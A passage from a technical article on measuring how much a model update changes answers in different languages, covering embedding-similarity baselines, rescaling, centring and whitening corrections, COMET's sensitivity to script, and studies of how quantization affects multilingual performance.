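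Sharing one model among many languages may also contribute. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, compared older multilingual models with English-only and Spanish-only ones from the same families. The multilingual models were more anisotropic and split words into more tokens, but the study can't establish whether either causes the other.

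The number of tokens can also raise the baseline directly. Many encoders embed a text by averaging the vectors of its tokens, which cancels out much of what is specific to each token and keeps what they have in common. If single tokens have an average cosine of 0.25 and differ independently, averages over $n$ tokens have a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3/n}$$

This gives 0.87 for a 20-token English sentence and 0.97 for its 90-token Bengali translation. The rise should be smaller in real sentences because their tokens are related. For multilingual BERT, Rajaee and Pilehvar's averages were 0.24 to 0.27 for single tokens, and Hämmerl and colleagues' averages were 0.49 to 0.69 for whole sentences, although the two studies used different versions of the model. The baseline therefore has to come from texts about as long as the answers the monitor will compare.

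### Baselines of newer encoders

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, measured random pairs in five commercial or recent encoders, using about 400 sentences each in Bengali, English and Hindi:

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.149 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.319 |
| Gemini-Embedding-001 | 0.574 |
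| Mistral-Embed | 0.700 |

With a threshold of 0.60, unrelated texts would usually count as unchanged under Mistral's encoder and often under Gemini's. The averages pool the three languages, so they don't show whether Bengali has a higher baseline than English. About two-thirds of the random pairs mix two languages, which probably makes the averages lower than they would be for pairs in the same language.

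A high baseline doesn't mean an encoder is bad. Across the five encoders, Sadab and Sakhawat found no significant correlation between the baseline and how well the embeddings worked for recognizing emotions, although five is too few to rule out a correlation.

*SEA-BED* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compares sentences across pairs of languages. The encoder multilingual-e5-large-instruct gave unrelated sentences similarities of 0.75 to 0.81. A second encoder, multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2, kept unrelated sentences well apart but gave related sentences similarities of only 0.12 to 0.59 when one was in Burmese. A lower threshold for Burmese might help, but only if unrelated Burmese pairs score lower still.

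### Rescaling by the baseline

The simplest correction puts unrelated texts at 0 and identical texts at 1 in every language:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{s - b_\ell}{1 - b_\ell}$$

With the Sentence-BERT baselines, this gives:

| Raw similarity | English ($b$ = 0.17) | Swahili ($b$ = 0.59) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

A raw score of 0.70 is therefore much better evidence of similar content in English than in Swahili. The English threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.52 after rescaling, which corresponds to a raw score of 0.80 in Swahili.

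The correction is easier to interpret in terms of distance. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

$$1 - \hat{s} = \frac{1 - s}{1 - b_\ell}$$

so rescaling divides the distance between two answers by the average distance between unrelated texts. A raw distance of 0.30 is 36% of that average in English and 73% in Swahili.

The method comes from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, a metric for comparing a generated text with a reference. BERTScore embeds every token separately and matches it to the most similar token in the other text. For a reference with tokens $x_i$ and a generated text with tokens $y_j$, recall is

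$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

Precision is calculated the same way starting from the generated text, and the final score combines the two. (Learned translation metrics such as COMET also train a model on human ratings.) Even unrelated sentences get a fairly high BERTScore, partly because every token is scored against its best match. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired a million random web sentences for each language and model, and used their average score as $b$.

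BERTScore rescales its scores only to make them easier to read. Its default setup used one encoder for English, another for Chinese and multilingual BERT for other languages, so equal scores in English and Swahili would come from different models. Rescaling aligns the two ends of the scale, but the same rewording could still score 0.8 in one language and 0.6 in the other.

Rescaling also never changes the order of scores within a language. If the scores of harmless and harmful updates overlap in Swahili before rescaling, they still overlap afterward. Rescaling can therefore fix a calibration failure but not a sensitivity failure.

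The correction becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 1. With XLM-R, $1 - b$ is 0.003 in English and 0.005 in Swahili, so a raw difference of 0.001 becomes 0.33 in English and 0.20 in Swahili. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, used the same formula on the internal vectors of ten models. They plotted uncorrected values for individual layers because the correction can exaggerate differences where the baseline is near 1. Their baseline came from random questions in the source language, usually English. It corrects for differences between models and layers, but not between languages.

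### Which random pairs to use

Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, so they are more alike than two random sentences even when they disagree. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) collected different people's answers to the same prompts in 13 languages. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, these answers had an average similarity of 0.657, while Sadab and Sakhawat's random sentences averaged 0.149 with the same encoder. The texts also differ in length and language, but the large gap suggests that random sentences set the baseline too low for comparing answers. A monitor that flags similarity below 0.60 could miss a new answer that differs from the old one as much as two people's answers do.

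A better baseline for a monitor uses pairs of different answers to the same prompt, or at least to prompts on the same topic. This baseline shows how a large change would score. The alarm threshold should come from a separate measurement of how much an unchanged model's answers vary.

Averages also ignore spread. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026), which reconstructs text from brain activity, handles this by subtracting the baseline's mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

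$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For each test text, the researchers built 200 random texts by following the real reconstruction procedure but choosing among candidates at random. The baseline texts therefore had the same length and style as the test texts.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 in English and 0.08 in Swahili. A raw similarity of 0.70 is then 5.3 standard deviations above the English baseline but only 1.4 above the Swahili one. But identical texts score 8.3 in English and 5.1 in Swahili. This version shows how clearly a pair of answers differs from unrelated pairs, but equal scores in two languages no longer mean that the answers are the same fraction of the way from the baseline to identical text.

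### Centring

Centring subtracts the average embedding $m$ from each embedding before calculating the cosine, whereas rescaling corrects only the resulting score. Two texts with embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, almost entirely because the embeddings share the first coordinate, 10. Subtracting a mean of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Unlike rescaling, centring can change which pairs count as most similar.

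Sadab and Sakhawat subtracted each encoder's overall mean from its embeddings, and the average cosines for random pairs all fell between −0.0008 and 0.0013 across the five encoders. They conclude that the differences between encoders came from a shared offset. But subtracting the mean makes the vectors add up to zero, which forces the average cosine close to zero for almost any encoder, so the result doesn't show that each language is centred. If the English embeddings lie on one side of the overall mean and the Bengali ones on the other, pairs within a language stay similar, pairs across languages become dissimilar, and the two cancel out in the average. This could be happening here, since a simple classifier could identify the language from the embedding with more than 99% accuracy for four of the five encoders.

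The developer should therefore subtract a separate mean for each language, using the same mean for the old and new answers. If the developer subtracted each version's own mean instead, the score would not reflect an update that moved every answer's embedding in the same direction, for example by making the model ruder.

### Removing dimensions and whitening

Centring removes a shared offset, but the embeddings may still vary so much along a few directions that those directions dominate the cosine. The developer can set outlier dimensions to zero, which is simple but works only if the encoder has such dimensions.

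Whitening equalizes all directions. It centres the embeddings, finds the directions along which they vary and divides by the standard deviation along each one. If $\Sigma = D \Lambda D^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the centred embeddings, with the directions in $D$ and their variances in $\Lambda$, each embedding $x$ becomes

$$x' = D\,\Lambda^{-1/2} D^\top (x - m)$$

A related method clusters the embeddings, centres each cluster and deletes its strongest directions (Hämmerl and colleagues deleted 12 per cluster).

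Two tests of these corrections measured how well the encoder found the English translation of sentences in 36 languages and how closely its similarity scores for sentence pairs matched human ratings. The baselines differ from those in the earlier table because they come from different texts and a different layer.

| Encoder and correction | Average cosine of random pairs | Correct translation found | Correlation with ratings, Arabic–English |
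|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.92 | 50.4% | 0.114 |
| XLM-R, 18 dimensions removed | 0.47 | 60.1% | – |
| XLM-R, cluster method | 0.00 | 69.0% | 0.316 |
| XLM-R, whitening | 0.00 | 70.0% | 0.355 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.35 | 85.2% | 0.772 |
| Sentence-BERT, cluster method | 0.00 | 86.4% | 0.722 |
| Sentence-BERT, whitening | 0.00 | 87.4% | 0.745 |

The corrections helped XLM-R a lot but left it far behind an encoder trained for the task. For Sentence-BERT, they slightly improved translation search but slightly worsened agreement with human ratings. The ratings are the more relevant test because a change metric needs graded similarity, and they give no reason to whiten an encoder that already works well. Hämmerl and colleagues also calculated the corrections from the same texts they then scored, which a monitor can't do for answers it hasn't seen yet.

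A correction calculated from English data helps other languages less than one calculated from their own data. Rajaee and Pilehvar applied the cluster method to multilingual BERT and compared its scores with human ratings of Arabic sentence pairs. The correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.64 with clusters and directions from the Arabic data, but only to 0.53 with those from English. For Spanish, it rose from 0.64 to 0.71 with those from the Spanish data and to 0.66 with those from English.

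Whitening each language separately takes a lot of text. An encoder with 1,024 dimensions needs more than 1,024 texts per language, because with fewer, some directions have no measured variance to divide by. The 1,012 test sentences of FLORES+ are too few, and OpenAI's larger encoder, which has 3,072 dimensions, would need more than 3,072 texts. With barely enough text, whitening would also amplify directions that contain mostly noise. Centring needs far less data, so it is the safer choice for a language like Swahili.

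None of these methods can restore a distinction that the encoder never made.

### Hubs and local scaling

Some texts are close to a great many others. A vague answer such as "It depends on the situation" may resemble almost every answer in the set, and a single baseline per language can't correct for such a hub. Local scaling gives each text its own baseline. Let $r(x)$ be the average similarity between $x$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours. A common version of the corrected score is

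$$2\cos(x, y) - r(x) - r(y)$$

Suppose a vague old answer and its replacement have a similarity of 0.80, and their average similarities to their neighbours are 0.78 and 0.60. The corrected score is twice the similarity minus both averages, or 1.60 − 1.38 = 0.22. A more specific pair with a similarity of 0.75 and neighbour averages of 0.55 and 0.60 scores 0.35, so it ranks below the vague pair on raw similarity but above it after the correction.

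Local scaling suits searches, where only the order of the candidates matters. A fixed threshold is harder to use with it, because pairs of identical texts no longer all get the same maximum score, and each score depends on which other texts are in the set. The neighbours should come from the same language, or the correction will partly measure how well the encoder mixes languages.

Mutual nearest neighbours are a stricter alternative. In *G-IdiomAlign*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) matched idioms in different languages by embedding their English definitions, and kept a pair only if each idiom was the other's closest match. This keeps a hub from matching everything. A developer could adapt the test by checking whether each new answer is closest to the old answer to the same prompt, and vice versa. The check needs no threshold and isn't affected by rescaling, but it would detect only large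 changes. It can also produce a bad match when nothing in the set fits well. In their example, the best match for a Chinese idiom about the wedding night was "white marriage", which means an unconsummated marriage.

### When similarity measures disagree

Anisotropy also affects measures that don't use a cosine threshold. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (September 2026), Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann compared four measures of how similarly a language model represents different languages. They applied the measures to 21 models in ten languages, then fine-tuned each model on English tasks and tested it in the other languages.

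The clearest disagreement was between GMM dominance and interlingual local overlap. GMM dominance keeps only the directions in which the embeddings vary most, then calculates how often a token fits another language's region better than its own. Interlingual local overlap keeps all the directions and checks how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages.

| Model | GMM dominance | Local overlap | Accuracy in other languages | Directions kept |
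|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 67% | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 60% | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 55% | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 41% | 3,477 |

GMM dominance does not distinguish the multilingual XGLM from OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English, but local overlap and accuracy both do. In Qwen3 and BLOOM, two directions contained 98% of the variance, so GMM dominance ignored all the others. Holmström and colleagues trained a classifier to identify each token's language. At the layers with high GMM dominance, the classifier did no better than chance using those two directions, but reached 96% to 99% accuracy using the ignored ones. GMM dominance indicated shared representations because it left out the information that distinguished the languages.

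Across all 21 models, local overlap had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy in other languages, compared with 0.52 for GMM dominance. A third measure, centered kernel alignment, which compares the overall pattern of distances in two languages, had a correlation of only 0.14. Local overlap was also the only measure whose correlation with accuracy persisted within model families. All ten languages have plenty of training data, though, and Holmström and colleagues don't know whether the result extends to languages with less.

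The random-pair baseline would not have revealed this failure, because it was 0.99 for both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B even though one model's variance was concentrated in two directions and the other's was spread over thousands. A developer who compresses embeddings to save space should therefore check how many directions remain and whether known changes still show up in them. Anisotropy is not a sign of a poor model here, since Qwen3 did best on the tasks.

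### Changing the encoder

Ye and colleagues show that a developer can't correct for a new encoder just by moving the threshold, because scores don't all change by the same amount. They scored 18,785 pairs of English definitions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and again with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The average score rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but scores for a tenth of the pairs rose by 0.01 or less, scores for another tenth rose by 0.21 or more, and one pair's score fell by 0.45. At a threshold of 0.617, 61% of the pairs counted as similar with OpenAI's encoder and 96% with Qwen's.

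Rescaling with the baselines from Sadab and Sakhawat would remove part of the difference, bringing the two averages to about 0.61 and 0.68. This calculation is rough because those baselines come from other texts in three languages. Rescaling also can't correct the order of individual pairs, which differed between the encoders (rank correlation 0.78). All the definitions were in English, so these differences arise even without a change of language.

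Languages add another layer when a monitor compares an answer with its translation. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a content filter for Singapore, includes a test of how similar English sentences are to their machine translations:

| Language | Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | Cohere embed-v4.0 | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.740 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Malay | 0.809 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| Tamil | 0.696 | 0.351 | 0.641 |

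Moving from Cohere's version 3 to version 4 lowers the average similarity between English sentences and their translations by 0.08 in Chinese and 0.35 in Tamil. With version 4, an English sentence and its Tamil translation would usually score below a threshold of 0.60 and be counted as a change. Some of the translations may be poor, but all three encoders scored the same ones.

Gong (2026) compared the distance between translations with a baseline, the distance between different words in the same language. The test covered 13 encoders, but only on English and Chinese word lists. For LaBSE, an encoder trained on translations, the distance between translations was a little under half the baseline. For XLM-R it was about 1.2 times the baseline, so words were generally closer to other words in their own language than to their translations.

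Long answers raise a further problem because encoders have a maximum input length. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) used LaBSE, which ignores text beyond its limit, on answers that were often longer than 500 words in English. As a check, the researchers also split each answer into 250-word windows, embedded each window and averaged the results. Setting the window size in tokens would be safer for other languages. An encoder with a 512-token limit could read 25 of the 20-token English sentences from the earlier example but fewer than six of the 90-token Bengali ones, so it would miss any change from the seventh Bengali sentence onward.

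### A result that survived three encoders

Some findings hold up despite these problems. Davey and colleagues tested in 13 languages whether language models give less varied answers than people do. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 models, using 390 prompts, and compared the similarity among one model's answers with the similarity among the human answers. They repeated the analysis with two more encoders and with an encoder-free measure, the proportion of four-character sequences that two answers share.

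| Measure | Same model | Different people | Gap | Languages with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 | 13 of 13 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 | 13 of 13 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 | 13 of 13 |
| Shared four-character sequences | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 13 of 13 |

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap for BGE-M3 or for the shared sequences.

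The human answers act as a baseline in the same language, on the same prompts and with the same encoder. Both the models' answers and the human answers tended to have higher raw similarity in languages that take more tokens, so most of the effect cancelled when Davey and colleagues subtracted one from the other.

The order of the languages was much less stable. Basque had the smallest gap on every measure. For the other twelve languages, the encoders largely agreed (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.85), but the correlation with the order from shared character sequences was 0.38, which was not significant. The character-sequence measure is itself biased by language, since four characters hold far more content in Chinese than in English. The prompts also differed between languages, so even a perfect measure could have ranked the languages partly by topic.

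Low similarity can also come from broken text. In Japanese and Basque, the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, produced incoherent strings of characters that made its answers seem unusually varied. The researchers discovered this only when they read the answers.

The gap in this study was large, but an update that moves similarity by only 0.02 might not show up consistently across encoders. The developer can repeat the same check by scoring the English and Swahili answers with two or three unrelated encoders and a lexical measure, and comparing each score with that measure's baseline for the language. If they all show a change in Swahili, the change is probably real. The claim that Swahili changed more than English needs stronger evidence, because the measures would also have to agree on that order.

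## Checking whether a difference lies in the model or in the metric

A developer who has chosen a unit and corrected for each language's baseline may still get a higher score for Swahili than for English. Four checks, roughly in order of effort, help to show whether the update changed the model's Swahili more or the metric exaggerates changes in Swahili:

1. Score two runs of the same unchanged model.
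2. Keep the content of the text and change only its script.
3. Introduce a change of known size in every language.
4. Compare the scores with human judgments or task results.

### Two runs of an unchanged model

The old version of the model answers every prompt twice, with the same settings used to compare it with the new version, and the metric measures the distance between the two sets of answers. If the average distance is 0.02 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, the update's scores of 0.03 and 0.06 are only slightly above what random variation produces, and the gap between the languages existed before the update.

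Equal scores in this check don't prove that the metric transfers. On a fixed text, KL divergence between two runs of an unchanged model is close to zero in every language, even if the same real change would score three times as high in one language as in the others.

The scoring software also has to stay the same. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored the same translations with an outdated and a current version of the software for COMET, a translation metric. With the current version, the score rose from 0.796 to 0.837 for English into German but fell from 0.911 to 0.862 for English into Chinese. A developer who upgraded the software between two measurements would think that the German translations had improved and the Chinese ones had become worse. COMET is itself a neural network, and compressing it to 8 bits caused a similar problem. Scores for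 Chinese into English rose from 0.799 to 0.872, while their rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.15 to 0.08.

Task results vary by chance too. Soualhi treats a change in accuracy $\Delta$ as noise if it is smaller than the combined standard error of the two measurements:

$$|\Delta| < \sqrt{SE_{\text{old}}^2 + SE_{\text{new}}^2}$$

With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, each standard error is about 1.6 percentage points and the combined standard error is 2.2, so a drop of 2 points would count as noise. A limit of one combined standard error is lenient, because independent measurements of an unchanged model would differ by more than that about a third of the time. Doubling the limit reduces that to about 5%. If both versions answer the same questions, a paired test can detect smaller changes.

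### The same text in another script

COMET takes a source sentence, a translation and a reference translation, encodes all three with XLM-R, and predicts how a person would rate the translation. Comparing its scores between languages assumes, among other things, that the script doesn't matter. If $\pi$ rewrites a text in another script, then for a source $s$, a translation $t$ and a reference $r$,

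$$\text{COMET}(s, \pi(t), \pi(r)) = \text{COMET}(s, t, r)$$

In *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, Salvin and Hingmire (2026) tested this on 1,400 translations from English into each of five Indian languages, with human ratings of up to 25 points. They used the program IndicXlit to rewrite the translations and references in the Latin alphabet, and left the English sources and human ratings unchanged.

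One Malayalam translation, of a sentence about a rugby team's final match, had no errors and a rating of 25. COMET gave it 94.4 out of 100 in Malayalam script and 56.2 in Latin script. The averages also changed, as did the rank correlation between COMET's scores and the human ratings:

| Language | Average score, own script | Average score, Latin script | Correlation, own script | Correlation, Latin script |
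|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Malayalam | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Most COMET scores fell when the text was romanized, so these results don't mean that COMET is biased towards Latin script. The encoder was probably trained on less romanized text than text in the original scripts, and XLM-R's tokenizer used 78% more tokens per word for romanized Tamil than for Tamil script.

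Salvin and Hingmire also compared the languages in their own scripts, where script family (Devanagari for Hindi and Marathi, other scripts for the rest) explained 22.9% of the variance in COMET scores. After romanization, it explained 1.5%. They conclude that script is the main cause of the differences between these languages.

But part of the 22.9% may reflect real differences in translation quality, since about 43% of the Hindi and Marathi translations had errors of the highest severity, compared with 13% in the other three languages. The drop to 1.5% doesn't rule this out, because romanization also made COMET worse at distinguishing good translations from bad ones, which would shrink real differences as well. Comparing the same translation in two scripts avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence.

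A developer can apply this check to any metric that scores finished text by romanizing both the old and new answers and measuring the distance again. The check is less useful for token-level divergence, because the model may really be worse at predicting romanized text. It also can't help with Swahili, which already uses the Latin alphabet.

### Does transliteration add noise?

Romanization may have made the translations worse, in which case the lower COMET scores are accurate. IndicXlit makes mistakes. In the opposite direction, from Latin into Indian scripts, its first suggestion matches the expected word 60.5% of the time, although many of the mismatches are minor spelling differences.

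Salvin and Hingmire reply that bad transliteration should have hurt every metric. COMET's correlation with the ratings fell by 0.19 to 0.39, but that of BERTScore fell by only 0.04 to 0.06, and metrics that compare words or characters barely changed. (Two of these appear to reverse direction for Tamil, probably because the paper swapped their values.)

This reply is weaker than it looks because IndicXlit is deterministic, so it should misspell a given word the same way in the translation and in the reference. The two texts still match, so the mistake won't affect a metric that counts matching words or characters. COMET's score depends on recognizing the word, so the same misspelling could distort it.

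Salvin and Hingmire's other argument comes from a Marathi translation with a human rating of 0 out of 25, whose COMET score rose 26.1 points when it was romanized. Changing the script can't have improved the translation, so the score must have risen for some other reason. It is still unclear how much of the average drop in the other languages comes from transliteration errors. They acknowledge that asking people to rate the romanized text would answer this. Serbian would also allow a cleaner test, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin, and converting between the two is almost mechanical.

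### Earlier evidence about COMET

COMET's scale may not be the same for every language. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) compared metrics using 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 translation systems. COMET identified the better of two systems most often, in 83.4% of system pairs. But when they plotted differences in COMET scores against differences in human ratings, the range of values varied between language pairs. A gain of one point could therefore mean a larger improvement in one language than in another.

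One cause of score gaps between languages may be the human ratings used to train COMET. Zouhar and colleagues found that the average rating ranged from 0.51 for German into Czech to 0.91 for Hindi into Bengali. They then trained new versions of COMET on altered data. Removing the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings raised the average score of a fixed set of German translations from 0.770 to 0.790. Removing the highest quarter of the English–Chinese ratings lowered the Chinese average from 0.770 to 0.751. The translations and the tokenizer were the same each time, so a gap between languages doesn't have to come from tokenization.

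### Why rescaling can't restore sensitivity

Salvin and Hingmire distinguish calibration failure (shifted score ranges) from sensitivity failure (poorer ranking within a language). When Marathi was romanized, the metric lost sensitivity with almost no change in calibration. Its average score barely moved, but its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.28. Scores fell by an average of 3.7 points for translations with the mildest errors and rose by 2.6 for those with the most severe ones, so the changes largely cancelled in the average but brought the scores of good and bad translations closer together.

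As with rescaling by a baseline, no correction that preserves the order of the scores can fix a sensitivity failure. Suppose people rate three translations 25, 20 and 10, and the metric gives them 70, 80 and 60. The first two are in the wrong order, and shifting or stretching the scale leaves them that way. Rank correlation depends only on order, so for scores $s$, human ratings $h$ and any strictly increasing function $f$,

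$$\rho(f(s), h) = \rho(s, h)$$

For the same reason, rescaling can move an alarm threshold to a better place, but it can't produce a combination of false-alarm and detection rates that wasn't already available.

Salvin and Hingmire fitted four kinds of rescaling on half of their romanized data and tested them on the other half. Rescaling reduced the average gap between romanized and original scores from 7.9 points to between 0.6 and 0.7, but the correlation with human ratings within each language stayed at 0.31, compared with 0.56 in the original scripts.

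Restoring sensitivity requires information beyond the score. A correction model was trained on token counts and on how predictable each text was to a separate language model, using four languages at a time and testing on the fifth. It recovered 17% of the lost correlation on average and 39% in Gujarati, the best result, but it made the ranking worse in Marathi.

### Quantile normalization

Calibration is easier to correct. Quantile normalization, which biologists developed to make gene-expression measurements from different batches comparable, gives every language the same distribution of scores. Each score keeps its rank within its own language and script and takes the value at the same relative position in a shared reference distribution $R$. With $n$ scores and $Q_R$ as the quantile function of $R$,

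$$s' = Q_R\left(\frac{\operatorname{rank}(s)}{n+1}\right)$$

Salvin and Hingmire used all the scores in the original scripts as the reference. This is their example with five romanized Gujarati translations:

| Original score | Relative position | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| 71.07 | 0.167 | 68.21 |
| 76.41 | 0.333 | 77.27 |
| 78.14 | 0.500 | 83.14 |
| 78.24 | 0.667 | 87.58 |
| 80.33 | 0.833 | 91.48 |

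Normalization widens the gap between the third and fourth scores from 0.1 to 4.4. With so few scores, the method exaggerates tiny differences, so it needs a few hundred scores per language.

On the full data, normalizing ten sets of scores (five languages in two scripts each) before pooling them raised the pooled correlation with human ratings from 0.300 to 0.399, while the correlation within each set stayed the same. The normalization didn't use the ratings, so this is evidence that the scores became more comparable.

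The main objection is that forcing all languages onto one distribution can erase real differences. In this data, 47% of the Marathi translations had errors of the highest severity, compared with 2.5% of the Gujarati ones, yet both languages have the same average after normalization. Salvin and Hingmire acknowledge this risk and recommend the method only within a single dataset where quality is similar.

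The paper's test also suits the method unusually well, because each translation appears in two scripts with the same rating, so the two sets for each language have the same quality. The paper doesn't report how much normalization helps when every language is in its own script, which is the case most developers care about.

A developer checking an update should calculate each language's normalization from the old version's scores, then apply the same normalization to the new version's scores. Suppose an update lowers every Swahili quality score by 20 points and does not change the English scores. Normalizing both languages again after the update would give them identical distributions and hide the Swahili decline.

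### Adding errors of known size

*XQ-MEval* (2026) tests translation metrics by adding the same number of errors to translations in nine languages. The researchers had GPT-4o insert serious errors, such as leaving out a phrase or changing its meaning, into professional translations of 102 English sentences. Native speakers discarded unsuitable errors, and the researchers combined the rest into translations with up to five errors each. A metric that transfers should give a German translation with two of these errors about the same score as a Lao translation with two.

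Most of the nine metrics did not. The standard deviation between COMET's language averages was 2.5% of their mean with one error per sentence and 7.6% with five. For xCOMET, a related metric, it rose from 10% to 29%. These percentages rise partly because the mean falls as errors accumulate. But COMET's mean would have to fall by two-thirds to explain its whole increase, to about the score Zouhar and colleagues measured for empty translations.

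Scores also fell faster in some languages than in others, so subtracting a fixed amount per language wouldn't be enough. The researchers subtracted each language's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Across the nine languages, the rank correlation between COMET and the number of errors rose from 0.42 to 0.48 for individual translations. The improvement is small, but unlike quantile normalization, this method doesn't assume that real translations are equally good in every language, because the researchers calculated each mean and standard deviation from translations with the same mix of error counts.

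"Equal" here means equal under a rating scheme that deducts the same number of points for every serious error, even though a missing phrase could matter more to readers in one language than in another. Lao, Vietnamese and Sinhala also had only one reviewer each, while the other languages had two.

A metric can also be tested on a known complete failure, such as output in the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET Russian translations instead of Ukrainian ones, and the average score fell only from 0.832 to 0.807. Chinese translations scored 0.540. An update that made a model answer Ukrainian users in Russian could therefore pass a COMET check, while a switch to Chinese would be obvious.

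The developer can run the same kind of test on model answers by putting a factual mistake into 10% of the old answers in each language. If the average embedding distance from the originals is 0.02 in English and 0.04 in Swahili, Swahili scores about twice as high for the same edits. The update's scores of 0.03 and 0.06 would then be consistent with equal changes in both languages.

This is harder for token-level divergence. Adding the same noise to the model's weights is technically an equal change, but it may damage the model's Swahili more than its English.

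### Compression as a test case

The fourth check is whether human evaluation or task performance shows the same difference as the metric. Compression is a good test case because studies disagree about whether it harms some languages more than others. The main studies are *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024), *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (Borgersen and Goodwin, 2025), and the 2026 studies by Thomas and Soualhi.

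| Study | Models | Bits per weight | Languages | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchisio and colleagues | Command R and R+, Aya 23 (8 to 103 billion parameters) | 8 and 4 | up to 23 | benchmarks, model judges, human preference |
| Borgersen and Goodwin | Llama 3.3 70B | about 4, 3 and 2 | English, Norwegian | multiple-choice and free-form questions |
| Thomas | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 9 | perplexity, multiple-choice questions |
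| Soualhi | small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models | 4 | 8 | multiple-choice questions |

Marchisio and colleagues, the first to study this broadly, reported that compression hurts languages with non-Latin scripts more. In the simplest 4-bit version of the 103-billion-parameter model, benchmark scores fell by 0.7% in Latin-script languages and 1.9% in the others. A better 4-bit method, which scales small groups of weights separately, narrowed the gap to 0.4% and 0.7%. For that version, they also collected judgments from people, GPT-4 and a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer):

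| Measure | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| Reward model, difficult prompts | −7.5% | −7.8% |
| GPT-4, difficult prompts | −13.6% | −10.5% |
| People, difficult prompts | −10.6% | −10.3% |
| People, easier prompts | −5.4% | −2.7% |

Benchmarks show more harm in languages with non-Latin scripts, but people judged the harm to be about equal across scripts on difficult prompts and lower for non-Latin scripts on easier ones. However, the benchmarks covered nine languages, while the human judgments in the table covered only French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean.

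The human results are also noisy. Each language had 150 prompts per set, which gives a standard error of about 8% on this scale. The 8-bit version of the same model lost only 0.2% on benchmarks, so it roughly stands in for an unchanged model. Its human results still ranged from −12% for Korean on difficult prompts to +12% for Japanese on easier ones. So although the figures of −10.6% and −10.3% are nearly equal, the real gap could be ten points in either direction.

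Marchisio and colleagues also conclude that benchmarks severely underestimate the damage from compression, because performance in Japanese fell by 1.7% on benchmarks and 16.0% in human judgments. But these percentages measure different things. The 16.0% drop means that people preferred the compressed model's answer 42% of the time instead of 50%. An answer loses a comparison whether it is slightly worse or much worse, so this figure shows how often people noticed a difference but not how large it was.

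### Small models at 3 and 4 bits

In Thomas's August 2026 results, the gap between Korean and English was much larger in perplexity than in accuracy. Japanese shows a similar pattern. For Llama-3.2-3B, log perplexity rose about three times as much in Japanese as in English, but accuracy above guessing fell by 67% in Japanese and 51% in English, which is only about 1.3 times as much.

Compression seems to have harmed Japanese more by both measures, but the measures differ on how much. The real difference between the languages may come partly from the compression method, which Thomas tuned on 128 samples of English text.

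Thomas then tried to repair the damage with a small correction for each language. In Llama, the corrections undid an average of 69% of the increase in perplexity outside English but only 17% of the loss in accuracy. Applying them only to the lower half of the model's layers improved perplexity further in the four languages tested but recovered just 9.5% of the lost accuracy. A developer who judged the repair by perplexity would therefore have chosen the version that recovered less accuracy.

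Soualhi's results show that script alone doesn't predict the damage. Gemma 4 E4B lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 3.9 in Hindi. Qwen 3.5 4B lost 2.7 points in Arabic and gained 1.6 in Russian, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B lost 16.1 in Russian.

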